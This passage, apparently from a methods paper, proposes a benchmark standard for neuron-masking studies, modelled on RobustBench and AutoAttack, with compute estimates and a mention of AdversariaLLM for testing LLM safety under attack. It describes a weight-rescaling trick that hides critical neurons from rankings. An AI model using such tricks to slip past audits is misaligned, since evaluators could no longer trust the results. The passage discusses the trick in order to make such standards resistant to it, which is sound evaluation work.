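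A masking standard would face the same objection. In a feed-forward part with a gate, a developer could divide one row of W_up by 1,000 and multiply the matching column of W_down by 1,000. The model's output would stay the same apart from rounding, but that entry of h would be 1,000 times smaller. The neuron would fall far down a ranking by the size of h, or by its response to noise, although masking it would do as much damage as before. Multiplying each value by the length of its W_down column, as suggested earlier, would defeat this trick, but a developer could invent others.

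The best approach is to copy RobustBench's. Every model is tested on at least a fixed set of neuron rankings, and a separate column lists the smallest k* found by any method. Both k* values are upper limits on the number of neurons needed. A study can also flag cases where random neurons do more damage than the same number of top-ranked ones. This check would have caught the failed attention ranking that Qin and colleagues obtained for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

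AutoAttack is still the standard test (*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, 2026). But Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which counts 186 models on RobustBench's four main leaderboards, lists no CIFAR-10 entry from after 2024, so new entries may have become rare. Bunzel also points out that robustness papers seldom compare their models with ordinary ones. The most robust model on each leaderboard was 4 to 21 points less accurate on unaltered images than the best ordinary model of its time. A masking study should likewise report performance before masking, because a model that is hard to break may not perform well to begin with.

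Other recent work has found weaknesses in the standard. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a later attack that did better than AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. In *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), Scionis, Melis and colleagues object that RobustBench compares models at a single size of change to the picture. When they used other sizes, nearly every defense changed rank, and 17 CIFAR-10 defenses moved by at least five places under one measure of size. They recommend comparing whole curves across sizes. A masking standard that compared every model at exactly ten masked neurons would have the same weakness.

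The closest equivalent for language models is *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a toolbox for testing whether models keep to their safety training under attack. Its record-keeping would also suit masking studies, because it stores every setting and the full sequence of token numbers given to the model, and counts model calls, elapsed time and arithmetic operations separately. It also corrects a problem with batching texts of unequal length. With Llama 3.1 8B, its code gave the same 256-token output as single-text processing 71% of the time, compared with 19% for the usual library function. According to its documentation, results may still differ slightly between machines even with identical seeds, so studies that use such a toolbox still need a replay on a second processor.

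### The added cost

For a method like that of Qin and colleagues, ranking neurons takes very little compute. Each ranking processes about 3,000 tokens, whereas measuring a curve from 0 to 10 masked neurons on a 100,000-token text processes 1.1 million.

The full design needs at most 20 curves, one for each of the 18 rankings plus the exact repeat and the replay. That takes about 22 million tokens, 20 times as many as a single run. If all 18 rankings agree through the tenth neuron, only the reference, repeat and replay curves are needed, and the 17 extra rankings add about 5% of the compute for one curve.

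Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per weight, or 144 billion for a 72B model. An A800 can perform at most about 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it reaches 40% of that, one curve takes about 21 minutes. A 72B model occupies four GPUs that work one at a time, so each curve uses 1.4 GPU-hours and the full design of 20 curves uses 28. The longest of the four RobustBench evaluations that Croce and colleagues timed took 15.1 hours on one older GPU, so the full design uses about as many GPU-hours as two of those. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, all 20 curves would take less than ten minutes at the same efficiency.

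Models that need thousands of masked neurons take much more computation to test. The published collapse points imply that the gate search Lu and colleagues ran on InstructBLIP took 289 steps over the ten categories. At 100 images per test, including the unmasked tests, that is about 29,900 image descriptions. Repeating the full search 20 times would be excessive. A replay could instead test only the unmasked model and the two ends of the interval where it collapsed, which takes 3,000 descriptions. A few more tests between the unmasked model and that interval would help detect an earlier collapse.

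Savings like this can change the result, so a study should say when it has shortened a test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ran AutoAttack with three of its four attacks, a quarter of the test images and 40 steps instead of 100. Accuracy was about 0.5% higher than on the RobustBench leaderboard. The study used the same shortened test for all its models, so comparisons among them are still fair, but comparing them with the leaderboard would make them look slightly more robust than they are.
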